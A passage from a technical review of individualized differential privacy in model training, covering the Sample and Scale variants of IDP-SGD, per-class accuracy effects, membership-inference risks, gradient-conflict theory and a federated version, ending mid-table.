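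IDP-SGD builds on two 2015 papers about simple statistics. Jorgensen, Yu and Cormode more often left out the records of people who wanted more privacy, and Alaggan and colleagues rescaled each person's data before adding noise. In IDP-SGD, Boenisch and colleagues apply versions of both ideas at every training step.

### How Sample and Scale divide the influence

Both forms of IDP-SGD start from a tuned DP-SGD run with a sampling rate q, a clipping threshold C and a fixed number of steps. Owners with looser budgets leave some privacy budget to spare, which could allow larger batches or longer training. Either would help the model, but the trainer would have to tune the run again whenever somebody changed a budget or withdrew. Boenisch and colleagues therefore keep the average batch size and the number of steps, and use the spare budget to lower the noise.

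Sample starts with the noise that DP-SGD would need if everyone had the strictest budget. With that noise, the strict owners' records can keep the sampling rate q, and the algorithm computes the higher rate at which each looser group would use up its budget at the last step. The average rate is now above q, so the batches would be too large. The algorithm lowers the noise slightly and recomputes all the rates. Each use of a record now reveals more, so every rate has to fall. The algorithm repeats this until the average rate is back at q.

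Scale gives every record the same sampling rate and varies the clipping thresholds. For each group n, it first finds z_n, the noise multiplier that DP-SGD would need if everyone had that group's budget. A record in group n is properly protected when the noise is z_n times as large as the longest gradient that record can contribute. Since the whole batch shares one noise scale σ, the threshold for the group has to be

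C_n = σ / z_n, with σ = C / Σ(w_n / z_n).

Here w_n is group n's share of the records, and the sum runs over all groups. The second equation sets the noise so that the average threshold equals C, the value that worked best for ordinary DP-SGD.

On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Boenisch and colleagues gave 34 per cent of the images ε = 1, 43 per cent ε = 2 and 23 per cent ε = 3. They took these shares from earlier work on how many people want strong, medium or weak privacy.

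| Budget | Share of records | Sampling rate (Sample) | Share of an average batch (Sample) | Clipping threshold (Scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 34% | 0.012 | 20% | 0.244 |
| ε = 2 | 43% | 0.022 | 46% | 0.430 |
| ε = 3 | 23% | 0.031 | 34% | 0.574 |

Under Sample, the third of the images with the strict budget makes up only a fifth of an average batch. Under Scale, it makes up a third of the batch but can contribute only about a fifth of the total gradient length. Either way, a record at ε = 3 has roughly two and a half times the influence of a record at ε = 1.

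All three groups use up their budgets at the end of training, which Boenisch and colleagues confirmed by tracking each group's privacy loss on MNIST. The alternative is to treat all records alike and remove those with strict budgets once their budgets run out. Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Privacy Depends on Others* that models trained this way tend to forget what they learned from the removed records.

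A strict owner's records are no harder to detect under the noise than in ordinary training at ε = 1. In the CIFAR-10 example, Scale lowers their threshold by 39 per cent, from 0.4 to 0.244, and lowers the noise by the same proportion, because the strict group's ratio of noise to threshold is z_1 in both cases. Under Sample, the Rényi formula gives roughly the same result. Relative to the noise, the strict owners' signal does not change, while the signal from owners at ε = 2 and ε = 3 becomes about 1.8 and 2.4 times as strong. Whether this helps or harms the strict owners depends on what the other owners' records contain.

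### The gain on average

Boenisch and colleagues first assigned the budgets to images at random. On CIFAR-10, ordinary DP-SGD trained at the strictest budget, ε = 1, reached 52.77 per cent accuracy. After tuning, Sample reached 57.86 per cent and Scale 58.03. With the settings that suited DP-SGD, which were used in the runs that gave the rates and thresholds above, Sample and Scale reached 54.89 and 54.92 per cent. Individual budgets alone therefore added about two points, and tuning the new methods added about three more.

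Sample improved accuracy by about one point on MNIST and by 2.6 points on SVHN. When 54 per cent of the images had ε = 1 and only 9 per cent had ε = 3, the gains were smaller, as expected with less spare budget. On text, Scale raised the accuracy of a small network that guesses a surname's language from 60.86 to 66.0 per cent, while a large pre-trained language model gained about half a point. Individual budgets added little computing time. Training on CIFAR-10 took 404 seconds with DP-SGD, 406 with Sample and 414 with Scale.

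Another test on MNIST suggests that the strict owners' records added little to accuracy in this setting. Boenisch and colleagues left out the 34 per cent of images with ε = 1 and trained ordinary DP-SGD on the rest at ε = 2. The model classified 97.6 per cent of test images correctly, almost matching Sample, which uses individual budgets (97.81 per cent), and beating DP-SGD on all the images at ε = 1 (96.75 per cent). Because budgets were assigned at random, the remaining images still included plenty of every digit. Boenisch and colleagues warn that leaving out the strictest group would work badly if it contained most images of one class.

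### One class at a time

In their central experiment, they set the privacy budgets by class. CIFAR-10's training set is balanced, with 5,000 images in each of its ten classes. Nine classes kept ε = 2, while the tenth had ε = 3, 2 or 1. They repeated this with each class in turn as the tenth. They do not say whether they used Sample or Scale, but the two forms give a class nearly the same influence at these budgets, so the choice probably matters little.

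The model recognized 67.76 per cent of aeroplanes (class 0) when they had ε = 3, 55.24 per cent when they had ε = 2 like every other class, and 25.76 per cent when they had ε = 1. The table lists the accuracy for each class in per cent, and its last column gives the mean over all ten classes when the class in that row had ε = 1. The mean was 54.8 per cent when every class had ε = 2.

| Class | Its accuracy at ε = 3 | At ε = 2 | At ε = 1 | Mean of all ten classes |
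|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (aeroplanes) | 67.8 | 55.2 | 25.8 | 53.5 |
| 1 (cars) | 80.8 | 72.8 | 46.1 | 53.7 |
| 2 (birds) | 51.3 | 36.6 | 9.5 | 53.9 |
| 3 (cats) | 52.9 | 32.6 | 6.7 | 53.5 |
| 4 (deer) | 57.0 | 40.1 | 9.4 | 53.3 |
| 5 (dogs) | 64.1 | 51.9 | 15.0 | 53.3 |
| 6 (frogs) | 73.5 | 65.8 | 40.6 | 54.5 |
| 7 (horses) | 68.2 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 54.5 |
| 8 (ships) | 77.4 | 68.5 | 37.4 | 53.5 |
| 9 (trucks) | 72.8 | 63.1 | 32.8 | 53.7 |

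Tightening the privacy budget for aeroplanes from ε = 2 to ε = 1 lowered their accuracy by 29 points, but the mean over the ten classes fell only from 54.8 to 53.5. The mean fell by no more than 1.5 points in any of the ten cases, a drop that could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs.

The harder classes lost the most accuracy. Accuracy fell by about a third for horses and by four fifths for cats. At ε = 1, the model recognized birds, cats and deer less than 10 per cent of the time, which is worse than random guessing. As under a shared budget, difficulty and privacy make each other's effects worse. On average, tightening a class's budget lowered its accuracy by 28 points, while loosening it raised accuracy by only 12.

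When one class had a stricter budget, the other nine gained about two points of accuracy, and when it had a looser one, they lost about two. Each change is smaller than the variation between runs, and every comparison uses the same baseline runs at ε = 2, so a single gain would mean little. But the other classes gained in all ten comparisons with a stricter budget and lost in all ten with a looser one, and an unlucky baseline could not produce both.

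These large losses came from a modest difference in influence. The rates and thresholds above imply that a record at ε = 1 has a little over half the influence of a record at ε = 2, so the strict class's share of the influence falls from 10 per cent to about 6. This probably matters so much because the classes compete. When a photograph could show either an aeroplane or a bird, the model favours the class that had more influence during training. A model with 55 per cent accuracy is uncertain about many photographs, so a slight bias changes many of its answers. This would also explain why the other classes improve, because the model mislabels fewer of their images as aeroplanes.

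### When a strict group gains from looser neighbours

Boenisch and colleagues also ran a test in which the strict group did better. They trained on MNIST with randomly assigned budgets, giving 54 per cent of the images ε = 1, 37 per cent ε = 2 and 9 per cent ε = 3. After 80 passes through the data, the model's accuracy on the images with ε = 1 was as follows.

| Training | Accuracy on the strict group | Loss on the strict group |
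|---|---|---|
| Sample | 97.43% | 0.105 |
| Scale | 97.26% | 0.112 |
| DP-SGD on all images, ε = 1 for everyone | 96.56% | 0.142 |
| DP-SGD on the strict group's images only, ε = 1 | 95.36% | 0.184 |

Under Sample, the model made a quarter fewer mistakes on the strict group's images than when everyone had ε = 1. The strict owners kept the protection they had asked for and got a better model because other owners had asked for less. The images are from the training set, but with noise this strong the model can memorize very little, so the result probably holds for new images too.

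IDP-SGD did the same thing in both experiments, although their results seem to contradict each other. It left the strict records as strong relative to the noise as they would be under a uniform ε = 1, and made everyone else's records stronger. In the MNIST test, the 46 per cent of images with looser budgets included all ten digits, so a strict owner's 7 benefited from thousands of looser 7s. In the CIFAR-10 test, none of the looser images showed an aeroplane, so all the extra strength went to classes that compete with aeroplanes.

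The two tests also use different baselines. The MNIST test compares the strict group with training at ε = 1 for everyone, while the CIFAR-10 test compares it with training at ε = 2 for everyone. Boenisch and colleagues do not report the accuracy on aeroplanes when all ten CIFAR-10 classes have ε = 1, which would match the MNIST comparison. Overall accuracy at ε = 1 was 52.77 per cent, so aeroplanes would probably have scored around 50 per cent, about twice the 26 per cent they got when only they had the stricter budget. If so, most of the 29-point loss comes from the gap between the aeroplanes' budget and everyone else's, and only a few points come from the stricter budget itself. An owner who keeps ε = 1 can therefore get much lower accuracy when the other owners loosen their budgets.

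Budgets can be random with respect to class, follow the classes exactly, or fall somewhere in between. If half the aeroplanes had ε = 1 and half had ε = 2, the class would keep about 8 per cent of the influence instead of 6, and would presumably lose less accuracy. Tian and colleagues show that when budgets follow the classes exactly, the loss of an owner with a strict budget can rise during training.

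It is unknown how closely privacy budgets follow the data in practice. Boenisch and colleagues simulated the budgets because they found no sensitive dataset that also records its owners' privacy preferences. They give the example of a medical dataset in which some patients might want more privacy to hide that they have cancer, and Tian and colleagues expect the same of people with stigmatized diseases. In both examples, the strict group holds the records that are most important for training the model to recognize the disease, which is much closer to the aeroplane experiment than to the random one. The average gains that Boenisch and colleagues report in their main tests come from the favourable end of the range, so they are weak evidence of how well a disease model would work for patients who have the disease.

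### Buying equal accuracy with privacy

If a looser budget raises a class's accuracy, a trainer could adjust budgets to make accuracy more equal across classes. Boenisch and colleagues tried this on MNIST. (Part of the paper labels the dataset as CIFAR-10, but the accuracies are all above 97 per cent, which is possible only on MNIST.) With ε = 3 for every digit, accuracy ranged from 97.03 per cent for the 9s to 99.06 for the 1s, a gap of 2.03 points. They then adjusted the ten budgets by hand until the accuracies nearly matched. With the adjusted budgets, the gap fell to 0.39 points under Sample and 0.88 under Scale.

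| Digit, easiest first | Accuracy with ε = 3 for all (%) | Budget that evened out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.06 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 98.95 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 98.47 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 98.39 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 98.16 | 2.05 |
| 7 | 98.12 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 98.09 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 97.93 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 97.78 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 97.03 | 6.1 |

The three digits that were hardest to learn, 9, 8 and 4, are also the three that were given a looser budget than before, and the budget for the 9s is by far the loosest. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts at even odds could become 62 per cent sure that a particular image of a 1 was in the training set, and 99.8 per cent sure about an image of a 9. Part of the equality also comes from lower accuracy on the easy digits. Under Sample, accuracy on the 1s fell by about a percentage point in exchange for much stronger privacy.

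Equalizing accuracy this way raises no objection when the data are handwritten digits. When the data describe people, owners of data that is harder to learn must give up privacy so that the model works as well for people like them as for everyone else. If their data is also the most sensitive, the greatest privacy loss falls on the people who wanted the most protection. Individual budgets are supposed to let owners choose, but here the trainer chooses for them, based on the accuracy of each class. Boenisch and colleagues warn that a trainer could nudge people into unsuitable budgets, and an accuracy target for each class would give the trainer a reason to do so. They suggest that owners choose only between levels such as high, medium and low, and that an ethics committee decide what ε each level stands for.

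The experiment still helps measure the problem. Classifying digits is an easy task and the starting gap was only two points, yet closing it took budgets that differed by a factor of twelve. If the owners of the 9s had insisted on ε = 1, the trainer could have equalized accuracy only by tightening the other budgets to lower everyone else's accuracy.

### Whether the individual guarantees hold

Individual budgets are worth accepting only if strict owners get extra protection for the accuracy they give up. Boenisch and colleagues tested this protection with LiRA, an attack that tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training set. The attacker trains many "shadow" models, some with the record and some without, and checks which kind the real model more closely resembles in its confidence on that record. The researchers used Sample to train 512 shadow models, each on 25,000 CIFAR-10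 images, with half the images at ε = 10 and half at ε = 20.

They scored the attack by the chance that it ranks a record from the training set above one that was not in it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attack was weak against both groups, scoring 0.537 on the strict images and 0.581 on the loose ones. The difference was statistically significant for four of the five models they attacked, but two versions of the paper give opposite signs for one of those four, which slightly weakens the evidence. They tested only this kind of attack and say that others, such as reconstructing records, still need study.

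They also found that images at ε = 10 were safer when the training set included images at ε = 20 than when all the images had ε = 10, but did not pursue this result. The strict owners' risk depended on the budgets other owners chose, even though their own ε was the same in both cases.

Kaiser and colleagues later explained why. Every training method satisfies a whole range of (ε, δ) pairs, with larger δ at smaller ε, and this range, called its privacy profile, determines how well an attacker can do. Two methods can satisfy the same pair and still have different profiles. One might use a record rarely and add little noise, while the other uses it often and adds a lot. Sample moves owners between these two cases. When most owners are strict, the noise is high, and Sample has to use the few loose owners' records more often to keep the batches full. Those owners still get the (ε, δ) they agreed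 to, but an attacker can do better against them.

An attacker's advantage is the share of true members the attacker identifies minus the share of non-members the attacker wrongly accuses. For owners with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻¹², in an ordinary run with 50,000 records and a batch size of 128, the calculated maximum advantage ranged from 0.15 to 0.4, depending on the budgets and number of the other owners. It was higher when the others had stricter budgets and there were more of them, and lower when the others had looser budgets. In tests with LiRA, the measured risk rose with the proportion of strict records in nine out of ten settings, including CIFAR-10 and several sets of medical images, but not in the full MNIST set.

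This creates a way to attack a particular person. A trainer allowed to use up to ε = 32 for each owner could use that much for the target and much less for the rest. This breaks no owner's limit, and the target's ε looks normal. Kaiser and colleagues tried this on a dataset of credit-card defaults, lowering everyone else's budget from 32 to 4. This raised the risk for 62 per cent of the 1,000 records they targeted and had no effect on the others. Measuring this required training 256,000 shadow models.

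Owners could also raise another owner's privacy risk themselves by agreeing to ask for very strict budgets. If five hospitals hold equal amounts of data and four of them collude, they control 80 per cent of the budgets. Sample would then use the fifth hospital's records more often, which would increase both its privacy risk and its influence on the model. The four hospitals would get a worse model. Kaiser and colleagues did not test this version.

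These experiments used δ = 10⁻¹², far below the usual 10⁻⁵. Kaiser and colleagues chose this value to make the effect easier to measure, and say that in theory the effect persists at other values but is weaker. The results therefore show that the effect exists, but probably overstate its size in a typical system.

Scale mostly avoids the problem. An owner's noise multiplier z_n depends only on that owner's ε and on the shared sampling rate and number of steps, so other owners' choices cannot change that owner's privacy profile. When Kaiser and colleagues repeated their tests with Scale, the trend was about ten times weaker, and they attribute what remained to the way different thresholds change the model's behaviour. In the main tests of Boenisch and colleagues, the accuracy of the two forms never differed by more than about a third of a point, so switching to Scale would sacrifice little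 accuracy. Its main drawback is that it works poorly with fairness repairs that need extra noisy counts.

For systems that keep Sample, Kaiser and colleagues propose adding a third number to each owner's guarantee, a limit on how far the owner's privacy profile may differ from that of ordinary DP-SGD at the same ε and δ, whatever the other owners choose. If Sample would exceed the limit, the trainer could switch to Scale or add public data with a suitable budget to balance the mix of budgets. The same risk could arise in federated training, where Lange and colleagues apply Sample to whole clients. A few hospitals choosing their own budgets could be enough to shift everyone's sampling rates.

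## Two owners with equal data and conflicting goals

Boenisch and colleagues found in experiments that giving other owners looser privacy budgets helped an owner with a strict budget when everyone held similar images, but hurt it when each class had its own budget. Tian and colleagues explain the difference with a condition that depends on how much influence each of two owners has and how much their gradients differ in direction. They adapted this condition from earlier work on datasets with far more examples of one class than of another.

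### When training makes a small class worse

Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, studied gradient descent on two classes of very different sizes, without privacy. Each step moves the parameters against the sum of the two classes' gradients. Call the small class's gradient g₁, the large class's gradient g₂, and the angle between them α. With a small learning rate η, one step changes the small class's loss by about

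−η ‖g₁‖² · (1 + cos(α) · ‖g₂‖/‖g₁‖).

The loss therefore falls only if

1 + cos(α) · ‖g₂‖/‖g₁‖ > 0.

A small step that lowers one class's loss also lowers the other's if the angle between their gradients is below 90 degrees, and raises it if the angle is above 90. If the large class's gradient is 60 times as long as the small one's, the combined step raises the small class's loss at any angle above about 91 degrees.

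Francazi and colleagues call the resulting early setback the minority initial drop. They trained a model on 60 examples of one class for every example of the other. Within the first pass through the data, it recognized all of the large class and none of the small one. Accuracy on the small class recovered only after the large class's gradient had shrunk. When they rescaled the two gradients to equal length at every step, the drop disappeared. After about 200 passes, the model trained with rescaling was better than the ordinary one was at any point in 3,500 passes.

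*When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) traces reports of the same order of learning back to the 1990s. In the experiments of *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026), training accuracy on the small class fell to zero before it recovered. But a large imbalance does not always cause a drop. On one network-intrusion dataset, with 110 records of the large class for each record of the small one, the model learned both equally well.

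Francazi and colleagues conclude that class size matters only because it affects the ratio of gradient lengths. Individual privacy budgets also affect this ratio, even when every owner has the same number of records.

### The condition with individual budgets

Tian and colleagues consider a strict owner 1 and a loose owner 2. They prove that, with a small enough learning rate, one training step lowers both owners' expected losses if

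1 + cos(α) · (q₂|D₂|C₂) / (q₁|D₁|C₁) > ς.

Here |D_n| is the number of records owner n holds, and the fraction is the loose owner's maximum influence divided by the strict owner's. The angle α now lies between the gradients of the two owners' losses. The term ς is positive and depends on the learning problem.

In the earlier example, the sampling rates are 0.19 at ε = 8 and 0.019 at ε = 0.6, so the owner with the looser privacy budget has ten times as much influence as the other. In the CIFAR-10 run by Boenisch and colleagues, the sampling rates at ε = 3 and ε = 1 differed by a factor of about 2.6.

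If ς is zero, the left side is the speed at which the strict owner's loss falls, relative to the speed its own records would achieve alone. The table gives this relative speed for three ratios of influence.

| Angle between the owners' gradients | Equal influence | Loose owner 2.6 times as strong | Loose owner 10 times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 3.6 | 11 |
| 60° | 1.5 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 90° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
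| 120° | 0.5 | −0.3 | −4 |
| 180° | 0 | −1.6 | −9 |

When owners have similar data, the angle between their gradients is small, so a strict owner gains from a loose one, and gains more the looser it is. This fits the random-budget experiment. When their goals conflict, the loose owner's extra influence can raise the strict owner's loss. If the loose owner has 2.6 times the strict owner's influence, the strict owner's loss stops falling at an angle of about 113 degrees. At 10 times the influence, it stops falling at about 96 degrees, so the strict owner can tolerate only a slight conflict before its loss rises.

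With more than two owners, the strict owner faces the combined gradient of all the others. When only the aeroplane class had ε = 1, each of the other nine classes had about 1.8 times its influence. If the gradients of all nine had pointed in the same direction, their combined influence would have been about 16 times that of the aeroplane class.

### How the proof works

The proof tracks how the strict owner's loss changes in one step. It assumes that each owner's loss has a gradient of limited length that changes only gradually as the parameters move, and that each record's gradient is within a fixed distance ξ of its owner's average gradient.

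Under these assumptions, two terms bound the change in the strict owner's loss. The main term is −η times the inner product of the strict owner's gradient and the noisy update. The other grows with η² and the squared length of the update. The privacy noise averages to zero in the main term, so on average it affects only the η² term. If the learning rate η is small enough, the η² term is negligible and the sign of the inner product determines whether the loss falls.

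To find that sign, Tian and colleagues split the update into the two owners' clipped gradients. They assume that every raw gradient is longer than its clipping threshold C_n until the very end of training, so clipping shortens each one to that length. The sum of owner n's clipped gradients then has length about q_n|D_n|C_n and points roughly in the direction of the owner's average gradient. Substituting the two owners' lengths into the condition of Francazi and colleagues gives the left side of the new condition.

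The term ς accounts for the error in the approximations marked "about" and "roughly". The gradients of an owner's records differ in length and direction, so clipping each one separately shifts the direction of their sum.

This term can be large. Suppose that both owners' average gradients are equally long, and that single records stray from them by up to a fraction x of that length. If R is the ratio of the two owners' influence, the paper's formula for ς comes to about

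(1 + R) · (x + x/(1−x)²).

The left side of the condition is at most 1 + R, so no angle satisfies the condition when x exceeds about 0.32. Single gradients in a neural network usually deviate by more than that, so the theorem will rarely guarantee that a strict owner's loss falls.

The true dividing line can be much closer to zero. Tian and colleagues work through a case with two parameters, in which the strict owner's average gradient is (80, −120) and the loose owner's is (−120, 80). The angle between them is 157 degrees, and each step uses equally many records from each owner. Gradients of single records differ from their owner's average by up to 35 per cent of its length, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. However, direct calculation shows that the strict owner's loss falls as long as the loose owner's threshold is less than 1.067 times the strict owner's. At that limit, the left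 side of the theorem's condition is about 0.015, so setting ς to zero, as in the table, would have been nearly right.

### What the theorem leaves open

Tian and colleagues prove only that when the left side is below zero, an owner's loss rises in some learning tasks. They say that it does not always rise.

The theorem also takes the angle between gradients as given, and the experiments track losses and recall rather than angles, so they don't directly confirm that conflicting gradients caused the strict owners' poor results. The learning curves compare IDP-SGD with the paper's proposed fix, not with a run in which all owners have the same budget. In a ten-class problem, each class already competes with nine others, so some of the drop might occur with equal budgets too.

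The guarantee covers the average result of one step and requires a small learning rate. Small steps are a drawback in private training because the privacy budget limits the number of steps. The theorem also does not directly apply to federated averaging, where clients take several steps on their own data before the server combines the results.

### Two owners on a line

A constructed example with one parameter, θ, and no noise shows how unequal influence affects the result of training. The strict owner's loss is ½(θ+1)², which is lowest at θ = −1. The loose owner's loss is ½(θ−1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. If the two owners have equal influence, training ends at θ = 0, where both losses are 0.5.

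Under Sample, suppose the loose owner's records enter training ten times as often as the strict owner's, and the threshold is 1 for both. For θ between 0 and 1, the strict owner's gradient is longer than 1, so clipping shortens it to 1. The loose owner's gradient has length 1 − θ, so clipping leaves it unchanged. Training settles where the two gradients, weighted by sampling rate, cancel. This happens when 1 = 10(1 − θ), or θ = 0.9.

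Under Scale, both owners have the same sampling rate but different thresholds. For a noise scale of 4 and a sampling rate of 0.05, Tian and colleagues calculate thresholds of 0.33 at ε = 0.5 and 3.29 at ε = 3, again differing by about a factor of ten. The pulls now cancel when 1 − θ = 0.33, so θ = 0.67.

| Training | Settles at θ = | Strict owner's loss | Loose owner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling, no clipping | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
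| Tenfold sampling, no clipping | 0.82 | 1.65 | 0.017 |
| Tenfold sampling, thresholds of 1 | 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.005 |
| Equal sampling, thresholds 0.33 and 3.29 | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.054 |
| Equal sampling, thresholds 0.1 and 1 | 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.005 |
| Equal sampling, thresholds 1 and 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The results differ because an owner's sampling rate multiplies its pull, while its clipping threshold only caps it. Sampling ten times as many records gives an owner ten times the pull, however short its gradients are. The loose owner's threshold of 3.29 never clips its gradients between −1 and 1, where they are at most 2, so only the strict owner's low threshold has any effect there.

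The last two rows show that the outcome under Scale depends on the length of the gradients relative to the thresholds. Thresholds of 0.1 and 1 give the same result as tenfold sampling with thresholds of 1, and thresholds of 1 and 10 remove the imbalance. The higher pair would need ten times as much noise as the lower pair for the same privacy, so a trainer could not simply choose it.

Sample may also hurt the strict owner in a way that one parameter can't show. Francazi and colleagues found that with small batches, equalizing the lengths of the two classes' gradients no longer prevents the drop. A rare class has only a few records in each batch, so its gradient often points in the wrong direction. The drop disappeared when every batch held equally many records of each class. At sampling rates of 0.19 and 0.019, the strict owner's average gradient comes from a tenth as many records as the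 loose owner's, so its random error is about three times as large. Under Scale, both owners supply equally many records. The difference seems to matter little in practice, since Tian and colleagues report that the two forms usually perform similarly and choose between them at random for each experiment.

### An early drop and a lasting bias

The early drop can be temporary, because the strict owner's loss can recover after its initial rise. In the one-parameter example, the harm is permanent because training settles on a model that favours the loose owner. Tian and colleagues call this a biased optimization objective. Under Sample, training in effect minimizes the average loss on a dataset that contains each of the loose owner's records ten times and each of the strict owner's once. They say the analysis for Scale is similar, though the bias can be milder, as in the example.

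The bias can occur without a drop. If training in the tenfold-sampling example starts at θ = 2, both owners' losses fall as θ decreases to 1. The strict owner's loss falls from 4.5 to 1.81 and never rises, but it still ends far above 0.5.

A drop can also occur without any bias. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and the loss is ½(x − 1)² for a strict owner and ½(0.87y − 0.5x − 1)² for a loose owner. Both losses are zero at x = 1 and y ≈ 1.7, so the model can fit both owners perfectly. Training starts at x = y = 0, where the gradients are 120 degrees apart. Each step adds the strict owner's gradient to ten times the loose owner's, with a learning rate of 0.01 and no clipping or noise. By step 16, the loose owner's loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.03, while the strict owner's has risen from 0.5 to 0.77. The strict owner's loss does not return to 0.5 until about step 55,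 and it falls to about 0.01 by step 300.

Which of the two dominates depends on whether one model can fit both owners' data. Private training tends to favour small models because total noise grows with the number of parameters, but a small model is less able to fit every owner's data. Even if training accuracy recovers fully, accuracy on new data may not. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy on both classes but still did badly on new examples of the small class.

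Accuracy at the end of training cannot distinguish an unfinished drop from a lasting bias. When only aeroplanes had ε = 1, the model recognized 26 per cent of them, and either could explain that result.

### When the budget runs out during the drop

Without differential privacy, a trainer can keep training until the drop ends, but with it, every step uses up some of each owner's privacy budget. In the two-parameter example, a budget that allowed only 16 steps would leave the strict owner with the worst model of the run.

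Tian and colleagues found that this happens on harder tasks. On MNIST, they gave digits 0 to 4 a budget of ε = 0.1 and digits 5 to 9 a budget of ε = 1, and the drop came about a quarter of the way through training. On CIFAR-10, they gave each of the ten classes its own budget, from ε = 0.5 to ε = 5, and the budgets ran out before the drop was over. The same happened on CIFAR-100, with 100 classes and budgets from 1 to 10. The drop came earlier on CIFAR-10 when they used image features from a network pretrained on other data, which makes the task easier.

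The length of the drop can also vary within one owner's data. In the MNIST experiment, the drop lasted about 100 steps for the strict owner's 0s and about 3,000 for its 3s. Tian and colleagues suggest that 0s are easier to learn because their shape is more distinctive.

Training for longer on the same budget doesn't solve the problem. By the Rényi formula, taking four times as many steps at the same noise scale would halve every owner's sampling rate. The accumulated noise would then grow in the same proportion as the total pull of the data. The ratio between the owners would not change either, because every rate falls by the same factor.

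The middle of training also matters, according to Tian and colleagues, because owners may decide partway through that they want more privacy. If nobody has attacked the model yet, the trainer could go back to an earlier version that used less of the privacy budget, and that version might come from the worst part of the drop.

### Why adaptive clipping prolongs the drop

In ordinary training, the drop ends because the large class's gradient shrinks as the model learns that class. Clipping delays this because it shortens the loose owner's gradients to their threshold. The loose owner's influence therefore stays the same while its loss falls, until its gradients become shorter than the threshold.

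Some newer methods, called per-record adaptive clipping, remove this last stage. They rescale every record's gradient to about the threshold length, including the short ones, so the trainer doesn't have to tune the threshold. But a record that the model already handles well then has about as much influence on the update as one it gets wrong. In the one-parameter example with thresholds of 0.33 and 3.29, the loose owner would have ten times the strict owner's influence at every value of θ. Training would move θ to 1 instead of 0.67, and the strict owner's loss would rise from 1.39 to 2.

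*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) describes quantile thresholds, an older kind of adaptive clipping. These thresholds can slow a strict owner's recovery for the same reason they slowed the unusual client's recovery in the earlier example.

Tian and colleagues tested per-record adaptive clipping with individual budgets, and the drop for the owner with the third-strictest budget lasted until the end of training. This agrees with their analysis, but it is weak evidence that adaptive clipping caused the drop, because on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the drop had also continued after the budget ran out with fixed thresholds.

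## Federated clients sampled according to their budgets

The experiments with unequal budgets described so far ran in one process that held every record. Lange and colleagues applied Sample to federated averaging, sampling whole clients instead of records. Each client trained separately on its own data, though one machine simulated them all. On every dataset they tested, individual budgets gave a more accurate model than giving every client the strictest budget. They did not measure accuracy for the clients with strict budgets, so it is unclear how much those clients benefited.

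### One round of training

Before training, each client chooses a privacy budget. The server converts each budget into a sampling rate with the same search that Sample uses for records, set so that an average of 30 clients take part in each round.

In their largest experiment, 3,383 clients shared those 30 places, so the average sampling rate was 0.89 per cent. Lange and colleagues do not report the rate for each budget. Boenisch and colleagues sampled records with budgets of ε = 1, 2 and 3 at rates in a ratio of about 1 to 1.8 to 2.6. If the same ratio holds for clients, and 34, 43 and 23 per cent of them choose these budgets, a client's chance of selection in each round is about 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 per cent respectively.

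In each round, the server draws clients at these rates and sends them the current model. Each selected client trains it for 15 passes over its own data. The algorithm then clips the client's update to a threshold that is shared by all clients and follows the typical update length during training. The server sums the updates, adds Gaussian noise once and applies the result to the model. A client's budget therefore affects training only through its chance of selection.

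Since the server adds the noise, the clients must trust it with their updates and their budgets. It must also keep its selections secret, because sampling protects a client only if an attacker cannot tell which rounds the client joined. Lange and colleagues assume that every selected client is available, and acknowledge that dropouts would make reliable sampling harder.

### What changes when the unit is a client

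There are far fewer clients than records. Lange and colleagues divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among 500 clients, so a round of 30 clients samples 6 per cent of them. By the Rényi formula, each client's privacy loss would then be about 46 times as large as it would be among 3,383 clients with the same noise. The server has to add more noise to compensate, and the sum it adds this noise to contains only 30 updates. With budgets of 1, 2 and 3, the models for CIFAR-10 and SVHN did no better than guessing, so Lange and colleagues raised the budgets to 10, 20 and 30. Even clients with the strictest of these budgets had very little formal protection, since, ignoring δ, an attacker who starts at even odds could become 99.995 per cent sure that a client with ε = 10 took part.

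A client also takes many local steps before its update is clipped. In these experiments, a client with 100 images took 15 steps per round, and one with 800 images took about 100. During these steps the model moves towards what best fits that client's data, so updates from clients with different data can differ more than their initial gradients did. Tian and colleagues' condition for a rising loss is therefore only a rough guide for whole clients.

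Strict clients may also take part very rarely. At the rates estimated above, a client with ε = 1 would join about two of the 420 training rounds, and about one such client in nine would never join. A client with ε = 3 would join between five and six. A strict client's two rounds might be 200 rounds apart, long enough for the other clients to undo its effect on the model. If its data are unusual, the model will then fit them badly, so its update will probably be large and clipping will shrink it.

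Client-level privacy also limits what a model can learn from one client alone, however often the server selects it. Suppose only one hospital sees a certain disease, and a model trained without this hospital has a 10 per cent chance of recognizing most cases. If δ is ignored, the hospital's participation can raise that chance to at most 27 per cent at ε = 1, or about 95 per cent at ε = 3. Record-level privacy is less restrictive because the hospital may contribute hundreds of records of the disease, and the guarantee applies to each record separately. Under a strict client-level budget, a model can learn unusual data reliably only if several clients hold similar data.

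### Overall accuracy

Lange and colleagues used three image datasets. Federated MNIST has about 380,000 handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, each of whom is a client. They split SVHN, which has over 600,000 images, among 725 clients, and CIFAR-10 among 500 clients.

They gave clients similar data by distributing the images at random, and dissimilar data by keeping each writer's digits together in Federated MNIST and giving each CIFAR-10 client an uneven mix of classes. They tested SVHN only with similar data. They mixed the budgets in the same two sets of proportions as Boenisch and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The strict, middle and loose budgets are 1, 2 and 3 for Federated MNIST and 10, 20 and 30 for the other two datasets.

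| Clients' budgets | Federated MNIST, similar | Federated MNIST, dissimilar | SVHN, similar | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, dissimilar |
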